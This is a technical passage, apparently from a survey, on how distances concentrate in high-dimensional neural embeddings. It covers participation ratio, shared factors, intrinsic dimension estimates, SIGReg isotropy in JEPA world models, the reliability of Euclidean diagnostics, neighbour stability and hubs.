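If an embedding's variance is spread equally over 2,048 independent Gaussian directions, the standard deviation of the distances between points is about 1/64 of the average distance. If the variance is spread equally over only 32 of those directions, the ratio is about 1/8. When both embeddings are scaled to an average distance of 64, distances typically vary by about 1 unit in the first and 8 in the second, though both store 2,048 numbers per input.

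The same formula can be written in terms of correlations, because the sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of the squares of all the entries in the covariance matrix. Once each coordinate has variance 1, those entries are correlations, and

$$PR = \frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\,\overline{\rho^2}},$$

where $\overline{\rho^2}$ is the average squared correlation over all pairs of coordinates. Suppose the typical correlation is 0.1, which would be hard to see in a scatter plot. Then $\overline{\rho^2}$ is 0.01, and the participation ratio is 89 with 768 coordinates, 95 with 2,048 and never more than 100, however wide the network. Past a certain width, extra coordinates hardly affect concentration unless they come with weaker correlations.

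Researchers also report an *effective rank* based on the entropy of the eigenvalues, which can differ greatly from the participation ratio. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* points out that entropy is more sensitive to a long tail of small eigenvalues. If one direction holds half the variance and 2,047 others share the rest equally, the participation ratio is 4 and the entropy-based rank is about 90. The participation ratio determines the spread of Gaussian distances. Both measures should be computed after subtracting the mean from the embeddings, since a large shared mean can dominate the eigenvalues even though it cancels out of every distance.

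The estimated participation ratio also depends on the number of samples. For $N$ samples from an $m$-dimensional isotropic Gaussian, which has equal variance in all directions, the estimate is near $1/(1/m + 1/N)$. With 2,048 samples in 2,048 dimensions, that is about 1,024, half the true value. A low participation ratio from a small sample may therefore be an artefact.

### Where the Gaussian formula fails

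The formula uses only the covariance matrix, and embeddings with the same covariance can have very different distance distributions. Heavy tails are the milder problem. If the directions are independent but not Gaussian, distances still concentrate at the rate set by the participation ratio, but the 2 in $2/PR$ becomes $2 + \kappa/2$, where $\kappa$ is the excess kurtosis, a measure of tail weight that is zero for a Gaussian. The constant is 1.4 for uniform directions and 3.5 for Laplace directions, whose density falls off exponentially on both sides.

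Variation in vector length reduces concentration more. Suppose we multiply a standard Gaussian vector by a random factor $s$, drawn separately for each input, whose square is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal chance. The coordinates all depend on $s$ but remain uncorrelated, and the participation ratio stays at $m$, so the Gaussian formula predicts strong concentration. However, two short vectors are typically closer together than two long ones in any dimension, and the relative variance of the squared distance never falls below 0.125.

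### Shared factors

The converse theorem of Durrant and Kabán showed that distances stay spread exactly when the relative variance does not vanish. To find realistic data of this kind, Durrant and Kabán turned to linear latent-variable models, in which a few hidden factors generate all the coordinates:

$$x_i = \sum_{l=1}^{L} a_{il}\,y_l + \delta_i .$$

Here $y_l$ are the factors, $a_{il}$ is the weight of factor $l$ in coordinate $i$, and $\delta_i$ is independent noise. Factor analysis and probabilistic principal component analysis both have this form. Durrant and Kabán work with the length of a vector, but the distance between two points is the length of their difference, and that difference follows the same model with the same weights.

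With a single factor, the relative variance of the squared length tends to

$$\lim_{m\to\infty} RV_m = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[y^2]}{\left(\mathbb{E}[y^2] + r\right)^2}, \qquad r = \lim_{m\to\infty}\frac{\sum_i \mathbb{E}[\delta_i^2]}{\sum_i a_i^2}.$$

If $y$ is standard normal, $y^2$ has mean 1 and variance 2. Then $r$ is the ratio of total noise variance to total signal variance, and the limit is $2/(1+r)^2$. When every coordinate has the same weight and the same noise variance, any two coordinates have correlation $1/(1+r)$.

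| Noise-to-signal ratio $r$ | Correlation between coordinates | Participation ratio in the limit | Relative variance in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 100 | 0.02 |

At $r=9$, noise makes up nine tenths of the variance, but however large $m$ is, the distances never concentrate more than they would with 100 directions of equal variance. The noise is spread over $m$ directions, so fluctuations in its contribution to the distance average out, leaving the variation from the factor, which lies along a single direction.

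The condition is that $r$ stays finite. The sum of the squared weights must therefore grow as fast as the noise, which means in proportion to $m$ when every coordinate is noisy. Too many coordinates that contain only noise break this condition. If a fixed fraction of the coordinates carries the factor, with unit weights and unit noise, $r$ is one over that fraction. The limit is 0.5 if every coordinate carries the factor, 0.22 if half do and 0.017 if a tenth do. If the number of informative coordinates stays fixed while $m$ grows, the limit is zero. Durrant and Kabán simulated this case with 25,000 points and saw distances concentrate as the number of irrelevant coordinates grew.

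Beyer and colleagues, among others, had conjectured that distances concentrate unless the data have few underlying degrees of freedom. Durrant and Kabán argue against this with an example in which the number of independent factors grows along with $m$, up to 1,000 of each, and the relative variance stays high. The weights in that example are random numbers between 0 and 3. Since none is negative, every coordinate contains something close to a common sum of all the factors. Any two coordinates have a correlation near 0.75, and the participation ratio is about 1.8. When Durrant and Kabán instead made the weight vectors of different factors orthogonal, the relative variance fell toward zero as they added factors. Both results agree with the participation ratio, so the example refutes the conjecture only if one counts degrees of freedom by the number of factors, regardless of how the variance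 is distributed among directions.

Durrant and Kabán also looked at real data with thousands of coordinates, dividing the median squared distance from each point by the squared distance to its nearest neighbour. On 25 adenocarcinoma samples with 9,857 gene-expression values each, the ratio never exceeded 1.67. On 42 brain tumours with 5,597 values each, it never exceeded 2.33, and an earlier study found that a nearest-neighbour classifier had an error rate of about 30% on these data. Four collections of text, with between 4,563 and 13,649 words as coordinates, had much more contrast. Durrant and Kabán suggest that the gene data contain many irrelevant measurements. The difference may also come partly from the sparsity of word counts and partly from the number of points, since the nearest of 24 other samples will usually be farther away, relative to the median distance, than the nearest of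 1,739 other papers.

### Class clusters

A classifier has an obvious shared factor, the class of the input. Suppose the members of each class have an average squared distance $W$ from their class mean, and the means of two classes are a squared distance $B$ apart. Two members of the same class are then $2W$ apart on average, in squared distance, and two members of different classes $2W + B$. The ratio is

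$$1 + \frac{B}{2W}.$$

The class-distance normalised variance from the first section is $W/B$ here. When it is 0.1, the squared distance to points in the other class is 6 times the squared distance to points in the same class, so the distance is about 2.4 times as large. When it is 1, points in the other class are only about 22% farther away.

Whether a 22% gap is enough depends on how much the distances vary around their averages. If the spread within classes has a participation ratio of 100, distances vary by about 7%, so the gap is roughly three standard deviations. With a participation ratio of 1,000, it is about ten standard deviations. Concentration within classes therefore makes a nearest-neighbour vote on the label more reliable, provided that $B/W$ stays the same, but it also makes the choice of neighbour within a class more arbitrary.

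Zhang (2026), in *Stochastic Separability of Embedding Manifolds*, assumes that the total variance of each class stays bounded as the dimension grows, because only a few properties, such as pose, vary among images of one object. If the class means also stay a fixed distance apart, the ratio above does not decline with dimension. If instead each new coordinate adds its own noise without separating the means, $W$ grows with $m$ and the ratio falls to 1. Zhang proves that two classes with distinct means and bounded total variance become linearly separable with high probability, under a condition on the direction of projection. The condition is needed because the gap between two fixed means along a random direction shrinks as $1/\sqrt{m}$, as fast as the spread of each class.

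Relative variance can also mislead when embeddings form clusters. Consider 1,000 equally common classes after complete neural collapse, with every embedding exactly at its class mean and all the means equally far apart. The squared distance between two random inputs is zero one time in a thousand and otherwise constant, so its relative variance is 1/999. A Gaussian with about 2,000 equal directions has the same relative variance and hardly any contrast. Yet in the collapsed embeddings, any point's nearest neighbours coincide with it and share its label. Relative variance mostly misses this because it averages over all pairs, and only one pair in a thousand is from the same class. For a classifier's embeddings, one should also plot a histogram of the distances, with same-class pairs shown separately.

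### Intrinsic dimension in trained networks

Much of the evidence about the dimension of trained representations concerns their *intrinsic dimension*, the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the surface where the data lie. It can be far smaller than the participation ratio. For example, mapping an angle $\theta$ to the 32 numbers $\cos k\theta$ and $\sin k\theta$ for $k = 1, \ldots, 16$ gives a closed curve, which has an intrinsic dimension of 1. But the 32 coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so the participation ratio is 32. The Euclidean distance between two points on the curve tracks the difference in their angles only at close range. The squared distance is 32 both for points a quarter-turn apart and for points half a turn apart.

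The common estimators of intrinsic dimension are built from nearest-neighbour distances. In $D$ dimensions, the number of points within a small radius grows as the $D$-th power of the radius, so when $D$ is large the second neighbour is hardly farther away than the first. If $T_1$ and $T_2$ are a point's distances to those two neighbours, the estimator TwoNN takes a mean over all the points:

$$\hat{D} = \frac{1}{\mathrm{mean}\left(\log T_2 - \log T_1\right)}.$$

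The estimated intrinsic dimension is about 10 if a point's second-nearest neighbour is typically 10% farther away than its nearest, and about 100 if it is 1% farther. The estimate therefore measures the contrast in distance among near neighbours, expressed as a number of dimensions.

Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, argue that estimates of intrinsic dimension do not track the true intrinsic dimension. Earlier studies of image and language models nearly all found that the estimate rises in the early layers and falls in the later ones. But the layers of most networks are Lipschitz maps, meaning that they stretch distances by at most a fixed factor, so the true dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next. (Standard self-attention is Lipschitz only on bounded inputs.) Estimates made separately for each ImageNet class in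 ResNet-34, an image classifier, rose too, so the contradiction remained. The estimators are also biased downward, by an amount that grows sharply with the true dimension.

For language models, they derive a dimension of zero. The vocabulary is finite and each prompt has finite length, so there are only countably many possible hidden states, and a countable set of points has dimension zero. This definition of dimension uses the limit as the radius shrinks to zero, which no sample of 10,000 prompts comes near. Researchers can still use the estimates to describe the cloud at the scale of its neighbour distances, but should not call the result the dimension of a manifold.

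Schulte and Rügamer then examined what drives the estimates, using the last token's hidden state for 10,000 Wikipedia prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. The ambient dimension is 4,096 at every layer of these models, so it cannot explain changes between layers. In the early layers, the distances to the first and second neighbours grew by about as much as those to the 32nd and 64th. Adding a similar amount to small and large distances pushes their ratios toward 1, so contrast among neighbours fell and the estimated dimension rose. Average cosine similarity stayed nearly constant, at around 0.2 for Llama and Mistral and 0.8 for Pythia. The vectors grew longer, but a uniform expansion would not have changed the ratios.

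The entropy of the eigenvalues was the closest match, rising and falling with the estimated dimension in the language models and in several image models. The participation ratio would lead us to expect this, since near neighbours lose contrast when variance spreads over more directions and regain it when variance gathers in a few. The similarity between the curves does not establish a cause, but ambient dimension can be ruled out without it.

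Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, measured Euclidean distances between vectors within each of five language models of about seven or eight billion parameters, using three sets of 50,000 short text passages. They expected the distances to concentrate, but this did not happen in all cases. The models differed enough that dimension alone would not have predicted the outcome.

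### LeWorldModel and the push toward an isotropic Gaussian

Some recent training methods are designed to remove the correlations that preserve contrast. LeWorldModel, a 15-million-parameter world model by Maes and colleagues, is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which learns by predicting one embedding from another instead of predicting pixels. An encoder turns each video frame into a 192-dimensional embedding, and a predictor estimates the next frame's embedding from the current frame's embedding and an action. The prediction loss is the squared distance between the estimated and actual embeddings. Minimising this loss alone allows a useless solution called collapse, in which the encoder maps every frame to the same vector and the loss is zero.

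LeWorldModel prevents collapse with a second term, sketched isotropic Gaussian regularisation (SIGReg), which Balestriero and LeCun introduced in *LeJEPA* (2025). It is a penalty for any departure of a batch of embeddings from a standard Gaussian. At each training step the program draws random unit vectors $u_1, \ldots, u_M$ and projects the $N$ embeddings $z_n$ of the batch onto each. It then compares each set of projections with the standard normal distribution through the characteristic function, the average of $e^{ith}$ over the projected values $h$, which determines a distribution completely:

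$$\mathrm{SIGReg} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\int w(t)\left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} e^{it\,u_k\cdot z_n} - e^{-t^2/2}\right|^2 dt .$$

The function $e^{-t^2/2}$ is the characteristic function of the standard normal, and the weight $w(t)$ keeps the integral finite. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, a distribution whose projection onto every direction is standard normal is itself a standard Gaussian. Maes and colleagues use 1,024 directions and add 0.1 times this penalty to the prediction loss.

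For a given number of coordinates $m$, no Gaussian concentrates more strongly than the standard Gaussian, which is isotropic. This is because the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $(\sum\lambda_i)^2 \le m\sum\lambda_i^2$, caps the participation ratio at $m$, with equality only when all the eigenvalues are equal. If embeddings with 192 coordinates followed a standard Gaussian, two unrelated ones would be 19.6 units apart on average, with a standard deviation of 1, or about 5% of the mean.

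*Beyond a single latent space* (Zhao, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes how neighbouring frames of a video are correlated and how that correlation decays with time. If corresponding coordinates of two frames' embeddings have correlation $c$ and are otherwise independent, the mean squared distance is $384(1-c)$, with a standard deviation of about a tenth of that. As $c$ falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the mean rises from 192 to 346, which is easy to detect. As $c$ falls from 0.1 to zero, the mean rises by only 38, about one standard deviation, so distant moments are hard to tell apart. This is a problem for any planner that ranks actions by latent distance.

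SIGReg sets the same target for simple environments as for varied ones. In Two-Room, a simple navigation task, two numbers describe the position of a dot, yet SIGReg favours equal variance in 192 directions. The encoder can approach this by folding the plane through many dimensions, much as the curve above winds through 32, or by filling directions with variation unrelated to position. Jang and Ryoo (2026) argue in *Latent Projection for Latent Planning* that noise fills the directions that carry no signal. They also note that when the covariance matrix is the identity, principal component analysis, which ranks directions by variance, does no better than choosing directions at random. Maes and colleagues had suggested that the mismatch between a simple environment and a high-dimensional Gaussian might explain their model's weaker planning in Two-Room.

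Balestriero and LeCun argue for isotropy by proving that an isotropic Gaussian embedding minimises the expected error of linear probes over the tasks people might later use it for. Das and Chaudhari (2026) reply in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* that this holds only in the worst case over all tasks, and that natural tasks have structure that unequal variances can reflect.

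They also show that SIGReg enforces its target only weakly. They took batches of 256 embeddings with 64 coordinates, restricted each batch to a random subspace of fewer dimensions, and adjusted the embeddings to minimise the penalty. Every batch confined to 48 dimensions passed the test for a standard Gaussian, as did 90% of those confined to 32. Drawing more random directions did not help, but a batch of 1,024 exposed the collapse to 48 dimensions. The proof compares two variances. If $r$ of the $m$ directions share all the variance, the variance of the projections differs from one random direction to another by an amount whose own variance is

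$$\frac{2(m-r)}{r(m+2)} \approx 2\left(\frac1r - \frac1m\right),$$

while the finite batch alone produces a variance of about $2/N$. When the two are similar, the penalty cannot distinguish a collapsed batch from a full one. With 48 of 64 dimensions the first is 0.010, against 0.008 for a batch of 256 and 0.002 for one of 1,024.

Since $r$ is also the participation ratio of such a batch, the comparison gives a rough estimate of how far a model could fall short unnoticed. For 192 coordinates and LeWorldModel's training batches of 128, the two variances are equal at a participation ratio of about 76, where distances would vary by 8% instead of 5%. Maes and colleagues take the rapid fall of the SIGReg loss as a sign that the embeddings approach the Gaussian, but a low loss is compatible with far fewer than 192 effective dimensions. In image encoders trained with the LeJEPA objective, Das and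 Chaudhari measured a participation ratio far below $m$ throughout training.

The other half of LeJEPA's objective also moves the embeddings away from the Gaussian. It penalises differences between the embeddings of several crops of the same image. When the embeddings of an ambiguous image's crops point in different directions, the easiest way to reduce the penalty is to shorten them. Ambiguous images therefore end up with shorter embeddings, and this variation in length keeps distances spread, as in the example with the random factor $s$.

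Das and Chaudhari then built a stricter regulariser, which spreads directions more evenly than SIGReg by making the cosines between embeddings of different images follow the distribution for random directions, with variance $1/m$. They trained image encoders with 256-dimensional embeddings on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and tested them with linear probes. Probe accuracy was 78.9% with SIGReg. With the stricter regulariser, it was 80.0% when length and direction were also forced to be independent, as in a true Gaussian, and 81.0% when they were not. Spreading directions more evenly improved probe accuracy even though it narrows the range of angles between images, so weak contrast between distances is not by itself a sign of a poor embedding.

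## What it means for a Euclidean diagnostic to be noisy

Concentrated distances hardly vary. We would normally call an instrument precise if it gave almost the same reading every time, but practitioners often call distances in high dimension noisy.

A Euclidean diagnostic has to detect a difference between distances. That difference can shrink faster than the variation around it, which leaves a weak signal, though more data fixes this. People also call a diagnostic "noisy" when a ratio of distances drifts toward 1, which more data does not fix, or when nearest neighbours change after the embeddings move slightly.

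### Two classes with equal noise in every direction

Suppose two classes have means a distance $D$ apart, and their members scatter around those means with independent Gaussian noise of variance $s^2$ in each of $m$ directions. Because the noise is the same in every direction, it doesn't matter whether the means differ along one coordinate or by a small amount in all of them.

For the squared distance between two members of the same class, the earlier formulas for Gaussian data give a mean of $2ms^2$ and a variance of $8ms^4$. For members of different classes the mean is $2ms^2 + D^2$, so the gap between the averages is $D^2$. In units of the within-class standard deviation, the gap is

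$$\frac{D^2}{s^2\sqrt{8m}}.$$

With $D = 8$ and $s = 1$, the numbers are as follows.

| Coordinates $m$ | Mean squared distance, same class | Mean squared distance, different classes | Gap in standard deviations | Ratio of distances | Chance that a single comparison is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16 | 80 | 8 | 2.2 | over 99% |
| 128 | 256 | 320 | 2 | 1.12 | 92% |
| 2,048 | 4,096 | 4,160 | 0.5 | 1.008 | 66% |

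The ratio is the square root of the ratio of the two means. The last column gives the probability that a random query is nearer to a random member of its own class than to a random member of the other class, where 50% is chance level.

As the number of coordinates grows from 8 to 2,048, the standard deviation of the squared distance falls from 50% of its mean to 3%, which is the concentration that the theorems describe. The gap falls faster, from 400% of the mean to 1.6%, because the relative gap shrinks as $1/m$ and the relative spread as $1/\sqrt{m}$. In unsquared distance, the spread stays at about one unit while the gap drops from about 5 units to half a unit.

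Equal noise in every direction is a harsh assumption. If the variances are unequal, $8ms^4$ becomes $8\sum\lambda_i^2$, where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the within-class covariance. Directions with very little variance then add almost nothing to the noise, even if the embedding has many of them.

### Ratios that drift toward 1

With enough images, one could estimate the ratio of 1.008 to many decimal places, so it is not noisy in the statistical sense. It is close to 1 because the noise adds 4,096 to both squared distances, while the gap between class means adds only 64 to the between-class one. Two networks with the same $D$ and $s$ but widths of 128 and 2,048 would have ratios of 1.12 and 1.008, though their class means are equally far apart. Subtracting the average squared distance within classes from the average between classes removes the shared term and leaves $D^2$ at any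 width.

A ratio can also rise toward 1 from below, which makes the embedding seem to improve. *Neighborhood Stability as a Measure of Nearest Neighbor Searchability* (Vecchiato and Bruch, 2026) describes the Dunn index, a measure of clustering quality that divides the smallest distance between clusters by the largest distance within one. Higher values are better. With 1,000 embeddings per class, the index in this model is roughly 0.3 at 8 coordinates, 0.6 at 128 and 0.9 at 2,048, so it rises as the classes become harder to tell apart by distance. The Davies–Bouldin index adds the average distances of two clusters' members from their centroids and divides by the distance between the centroids. Lower values are better, and this index worsens from 0.7 to 11 over the same range.

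Vecchiato and Bruch report that existing indices do not predict how well a search limited to the most promising clusters would find a query's true neighbours. They propose measuring the share of points whose nearest neighbour lies in the same cluster. This share does not depend on the size of the distances, so a ratio near 1 does not affect it, but it does depend on which point is nearest.

### Neighbours that change under small perturbations

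Beyer and colleagues objected that the nearest neighbour's lead can be smaller than the error in the vectors. *PAGR* (2026), a framework for retrieving documents for language models, includes a theorem that the set of the top $k$ cannot change if a perturbation changes every score by at most $\varepsilon$ and the $k$-th and $(k+1)$-th scores differ by more than $2\varepsilon$. Moving a query by a length $r$ changes each of its distances by at most $r$, so its $k$ nearest neighbours stay the same if the $k$-th and $(k+1)$-th distances differ by more than $2r$. This guarantees only stability, so an encoder with a systematic bias can still return the same wrong neighbours every time.

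At 2,048 coordinates, with 1,000 stored members of the query's class, the nearest would be about 61 units away and about a quarter of a unit closer than the second nearest. Moving the query a quarter of a unit, or 0.4% of its distance to the nearest point, in the direction from the nearest point to the second nearest is enough to swap them. A push in a random direction would have to be about 11 units long to have the same typical effect, because on average only about 1/45 of its length falls along the line between the two points. Nearly equal distances therefore make the choice of nearest neighbour sensitive to errors that favour particular directions, and much less sensitive to small errors spread evenly over all directions.

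In Lopez Fune's simulations of vectors with independent coordinates, the overlap between the neighbours before and after a small perturbation fell as the dimension grew, and the top neighbour changed more often. In *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality*, Lakshman, Munyampirwa and colleagues (2025) tested two popular search methods that save time by skipping most of the stored data. On a million independent Gaussian vectors, the methods missed more of the true ten nearest neighbours as the dimension grew, but on vectors in five clusters they kept their accuracy.

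Three recent studies measured stability in trained embeddings. Tran and Rossetto (2025), in *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, tested CLIP, a family of models that embed text and images in one space. They ran 190 text queries against about a million video frames, then edited the queries and ranked the frames again. Even adding a full stop changed some of the top results. Paraphrasing a query or cutting it down to keywords changed far more of them. The baseline instability across models and edits was 0.568, on a scale from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for no agreement.

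They also divided instability by the cosine distance the query's embedding moved, and concluded that CLIP overreacts most to trivial edits. That conclusion is weaker than the raw instability results because, for small angles, cosine distance grows with the square of the angle, while the scores shift in proportion to the angle. The quotient would therefore be high for tiny edits even if the encoder were perfectly smooth.

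Méroué, Gandon and Monnin (*Link Prediction or Perdition*, 2026) used Euclidean distance and a larger perturbation, retraining from scratch. Their models embed the entities of a knowledge graph, a database of facts such as "France has capital Paris", to predict missing facts. They trained seven kinds of model on three graphs with five random seeds each. On a graph of 14,541 entities, one model, DistMult, had a mean reciprocal rank (the average of one over the rank of the right answer) of 0.312, with a standard deviation across seeds of only 0.002. Yet two runs shared on average only 5.6 of an entity's 10 nearest neighbours. Random choice would give less than 0.01, so the neighbourhoods carry information, but a claim about one neighbour would often fail in the next run. Changing only the graphics card produced about as much instability. The experiment does not isolate distance concentration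 as the cause, since retraining also changes what a network learns.

Schumacher, Reichelt and Strohmaier (2026), in *The Impact of Dimensionality on the Stability of Node Embeddings*, varied the dimension from 4 to 4,096. They embedded the nodes of seven networks, such as citation and social networks, with five methods and trained 30 times at each setting. If higher dimension alone made neighbours unstable, runs should share fewer neighbours as dimension rises. With node2vec and ASNE, the overlap between runs generally rose to a high plateau. With GraphSAGE, it peaked at an intermediate dimension and then fell. The study identified neighbours by cosine similarity and used the training settings that worked best at 128 dimensions, which may have put the smallest and largest embeddings at a disadvantage. Still, the results show that wider embeddings do not always have less stable neighbours.

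### Averaging over many examples

The signal at 2,048 coordinates is weak only for a single comparison. Averaging over examples recovers it, at a rate statisticians have known for some time. *A two-sample test for high-dimensional data with applications to gene-set testing* (Chen and Qin, 2010) tests whether two groups have the same mean when there are more measurements than samples. Its statistic equals the average squared distance between groups minus the average within groups, excluding each point's distance to itself. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026), a survey, notes that this statistic is an unbiased estimate of the squared distance between the means, which here is $D^2$.

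With $n$ embeddings per class and no true gap, the statistic has a standard deviation of about $s^2\sqrt{8m}/n$. A gap of half a standard deviation in a single comparison is therefore about $n/2$ standard deviations after averaging. At 2,048 coordinates, the error in estimating the true value of 64 is about 15 with ten examples per class and about 2.6 with a hundred.

Measuring the distance between the two class centroids is the more common shortcut, but it is biased. Noise left in the two centroids adds $2ms^2/n$ to the squared distance on average. At 2,048 coordinates, the true squared distance of 64 becomes about 474 with ten examples per class and 105 with a hundred. Class-distance normalised variance divides by this quantity, so its true value of 32 in the model would come out near 4 with ten examples per class and near 20 with a hundred. Using fewer images therefore gives a better (lower)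 score, so comparisons should hold $n$ fixed or subtract the bias.

Classification improves in the same way. Assigning each new point to the nearer centroid is right about 93% of the time with ten examples per class and 99.9% with a hundred, compared with 66% for the single comparison. Nearest-neighbour accuracy also improves, though the individual neighbours stay arbitrary. With 1,000 stored embeddings per class, the single nearest one has the right label about 87% of the time, and a vote among the nearest twenty is right about 99% of the time. k-NN accuracy can therefore be high even when the distance ratio is 1.008.

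Averaging only helps if the signal has the same sign in most of the terms. Lakshman and colleagues give a counterexample from search systems that represent each document as a set of vectors. For every vector $v$ in a set, they also included $-v$, which made the average cosine distance essentially the same for every query and document. Adding up the distances from each query vector to its nearest match in the document preserved the contrast between documents. This sum also separated documents much better than the average did on real embeddings from ColBERT, a text search model. Centroids have the same problem when one class forms two groups on opposite sides of another. The two class means coincide and the corrected gap is zero, even though a point's nearest neighbour may almost always belong to the right class.

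### What higher dimension can add

The model holds $D$ fixed while $m$ grows, so every new coordinate is pure noise. If the class means instead differ by the same amount in every coordinate, $D^2$ grows in proportion to $m$. Starting from the same 8 coordinates, the gap is then 8, 32 and 128 standard deviations at the three widths, and the ratio stays at 2.2. $D^2$ only has to grow as $\sqrt{m}$ for a single comparison to stay equally reliable. Going from 128 coordinates to 2,048 therefore makes a single comparison more reliable if $D^2$ more than quadruples.

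Even with fixed $D$, a linear classifier can in principle be equally accurate at every width. Along the line through the two means, the classes are always 8 standard deviations apart, so a threshold halfway between them misclassifies about one point in 30,000. Projecting onto a well-chosen direction removes the noise for the same reason. However, finding the line through the means from labelled data gets harder as $m$ grows.

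High dimension also makes it easier to separate single points. Zhang traces this idea to work by Kainen and a 2017 theorem by Gorban and Tyukin, which shows that a plane can very probably separate any one point of a random sample from all the others. For example, a standard Gaussian vector with 2,048 coordinates has an inner product of about 2,048 with itself, while its inner product with an independent one is zero, give or take 45. A plane perpendicular to the vector can therefore separate it from millions of others. Researchers have used this to correct individual mistakes of a trained network without retraining it.

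Because points in high dimensions are so easy to separate, separability is weak evidence of learning. In 2,048 dimensions, a hyperplane can separate 2,049 points in general position under any assignment of two labels, including a random one. A linear probe trained on fewer such points can score 100% on them whatever the embedding contains, so only its accuracy on held-out inputs is evidence of learning. Zhang also cautions that higher dimension does not always mean better performance, although the paper's theorem favours it.

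### Single comparisons, averages and error bars

How far to trust a diagnostic depends largely on how many distances stand behind each number.

| Diagnostic | What it rests on | Main risk in the two-class model |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of the nearest neighbour, top-$k$ retrieval | One query's closest few distances | Neighbours change |
| Choice of plan by latent distance | Comparisons between single candidates | Weak signal |
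| Dunn index | The two most extreme distances | Drifts toward 1 as noise is added |
| Nearest-neighbour accuracy | Votes, averaged over test inputs | Stable score with unstable neighbours |
| Ratio of average distances | Averages over many pairs | Drifts toward 1 |
| Davies–Bouldin index, class-distance normalised variance | Centroids and average spreads | Depends on examples per class |
| Fréchet distance | Mean and covariance of each set | Depends on the number of examples |

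For diagnostics in the first two rows, a useful error bar is the margin between the chosen item and the next one, relative to the expected size of perturbations. For averages, the error bar should reflect how much the number would change with other inputs, and pairs of embeddings are the wrong unit for estimating that. Two classes with a hundred embeddings each give 10,000 pairs between them but only 200 independent draws. At 2,048 coordinates, treating the pairs as independent would give a standard error of 1.3 for the average squared distance between classes, but the actual standard error is about 9.4.

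The remedy is to resample inputs. In a bootstrap, one repeatedly draws a new set of embeddings from the old one with replacement and recomputes the diagnostic to see how much it varies. Some embeddings then appear more than once, and the distance between copies is zero. With a hundred embeddings per class, the copies lower the average squared distance within classes by about 41, which inflates the gap from 64 to 105. The copies also give many points a false nearest neighbour. Schumacher and colleagues, who resampled training runs, excluded comparisons of a run with itself for this reason.

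Resampling inputs does not capture the randomness of training. Estimating that takes several seeds, and extra epochs from the same seed are no substitute. *SeedER* (2026), on a system for searching knowledge graphs, reports ten seeds trained for ten epochs each, and cautions that the 100 checkpoints are not 100 independent replicates because those from one seed share a training trajectory. Likewise, a curve of class separation over 50 epochs from one seed does not contain 50 independent replicates. Such a curve needs error bars showing the spread across seeds at each epoch. If the conclusion concerns particular neighbours, the report should also give the overlap of neighbours between seeds.

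## Hubs and biased similarity scores

When distances concentrate, each point has many neighbours at nearly the same distance, and small differences determine which one is nearest. In most high-dimensional data those differences favour the same few points, so some points appear in the neighbour lists of hundreds of others, while many appear in none.

### Counting neighbour lists

For a set of $n$ points, let $N_k(x)$ be the number of other points that have $x$ among their $k$ nearest neighbours. Each point has $k$ nearest neighbours, so the counts sum to $kn$ and their average is always $k$. A *hub* is a point whose count is far above $k$, and an *antihub* is a point whose count is zero. Because the average is fixed, a dataset with hubs must also have points with counts below $k$.

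Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, measured the skewness of the counts, which is zero for a symmetric distribution and positive for one with a long right tail. For 10,000 points with independent Gaussian coordinates and $k=5$, the skewness was 0.12 in 3 dimensions, 2.1 in 20 and 19.2 in 100. Uniform coordinates gave 0.12, 1.5 and 5.4 in the same dimensions. Hubs also formed when a Minkowski distance with exponent 0.5 replaced the Euclidean distance.

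### Why points near the centre collect neighbours

Gaussian data show where hubs come from. Let $x$ be a query and $y$ a candidate neighbour, both with $m$ independent standard normal coordinates. Then

$$\lVert x-y\rVert^2 = \lVert x\rVert^2 + \lVert y\rVert^2 - 2\,x\cdot y .$$

The term $\lVert x\rVert^2$ is the same for all candidates, so it does not affect their order. The term $2\,x\cdot y$ has a standard deviation of about $2\sqrt m$ across candidates, and it favours different candidates for different queries. The term $\lVert y\rVert^2$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2m}$ and does not depend on the query. It accounts for a third of the variance in squared distance among candidates, and it favours the points nearest the centre for every query.

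A point's distance from the centre accounts for a third of the variance in its squared distance from a query. This has a large effect on which points are nearest neighbours, because they come from the extreme end of the distribution. With 10,000 points drawn from a standard Gaussian in 2,048 dimensions, a typical point lies about 45.2 units from the centre. A point two standard deviations nearer, at 43.8 units, is only 3% closer, but it should appear in about 45 of the lists of five nearest neighbours, while a typical point should appear in fewer than one.

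This does not happen in three dimensions, where the same 10,000 points are packed so closely that a point's neighbours are almost the same distance from the centre as the point itself. A central point has more points around it that could list it as a neighbour, but those points also have more others to list, and the two effects roughly cancel.

Radovanović and colleagues proved a related result for Gaussian data. Take one point at the expected distance from the centre and another a fixed number of standard deviations nearer. Beyond some dimension, the gap between their average distances to all other points keeps growing as dimension increases. When the second point is two standard deviations nearer, the gap is about 0.59 units in 3 dimensions and 0.96 in 100. The standard deviation of the distances from any one point stays below one unit, so the gap becomes large relative to it.

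### Concentration without hubs

If the points are instead distributed uniformly on a sphere, they all have the same length, so $\lVert y\rVert^2$ no longer makes some points closer to the rest than others. By symmetry, every point has an expected count of exactly $k$. The distances still concentrate. In 2,048 dimensions their standard deviation is about 1.1% of their mean, compared with 1.6% for Gaussian data. Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2026), in *GICDM*, confirmed with 20,000 points in 32 dimensions that hubs form in the Gaussian data but not on the sphere.

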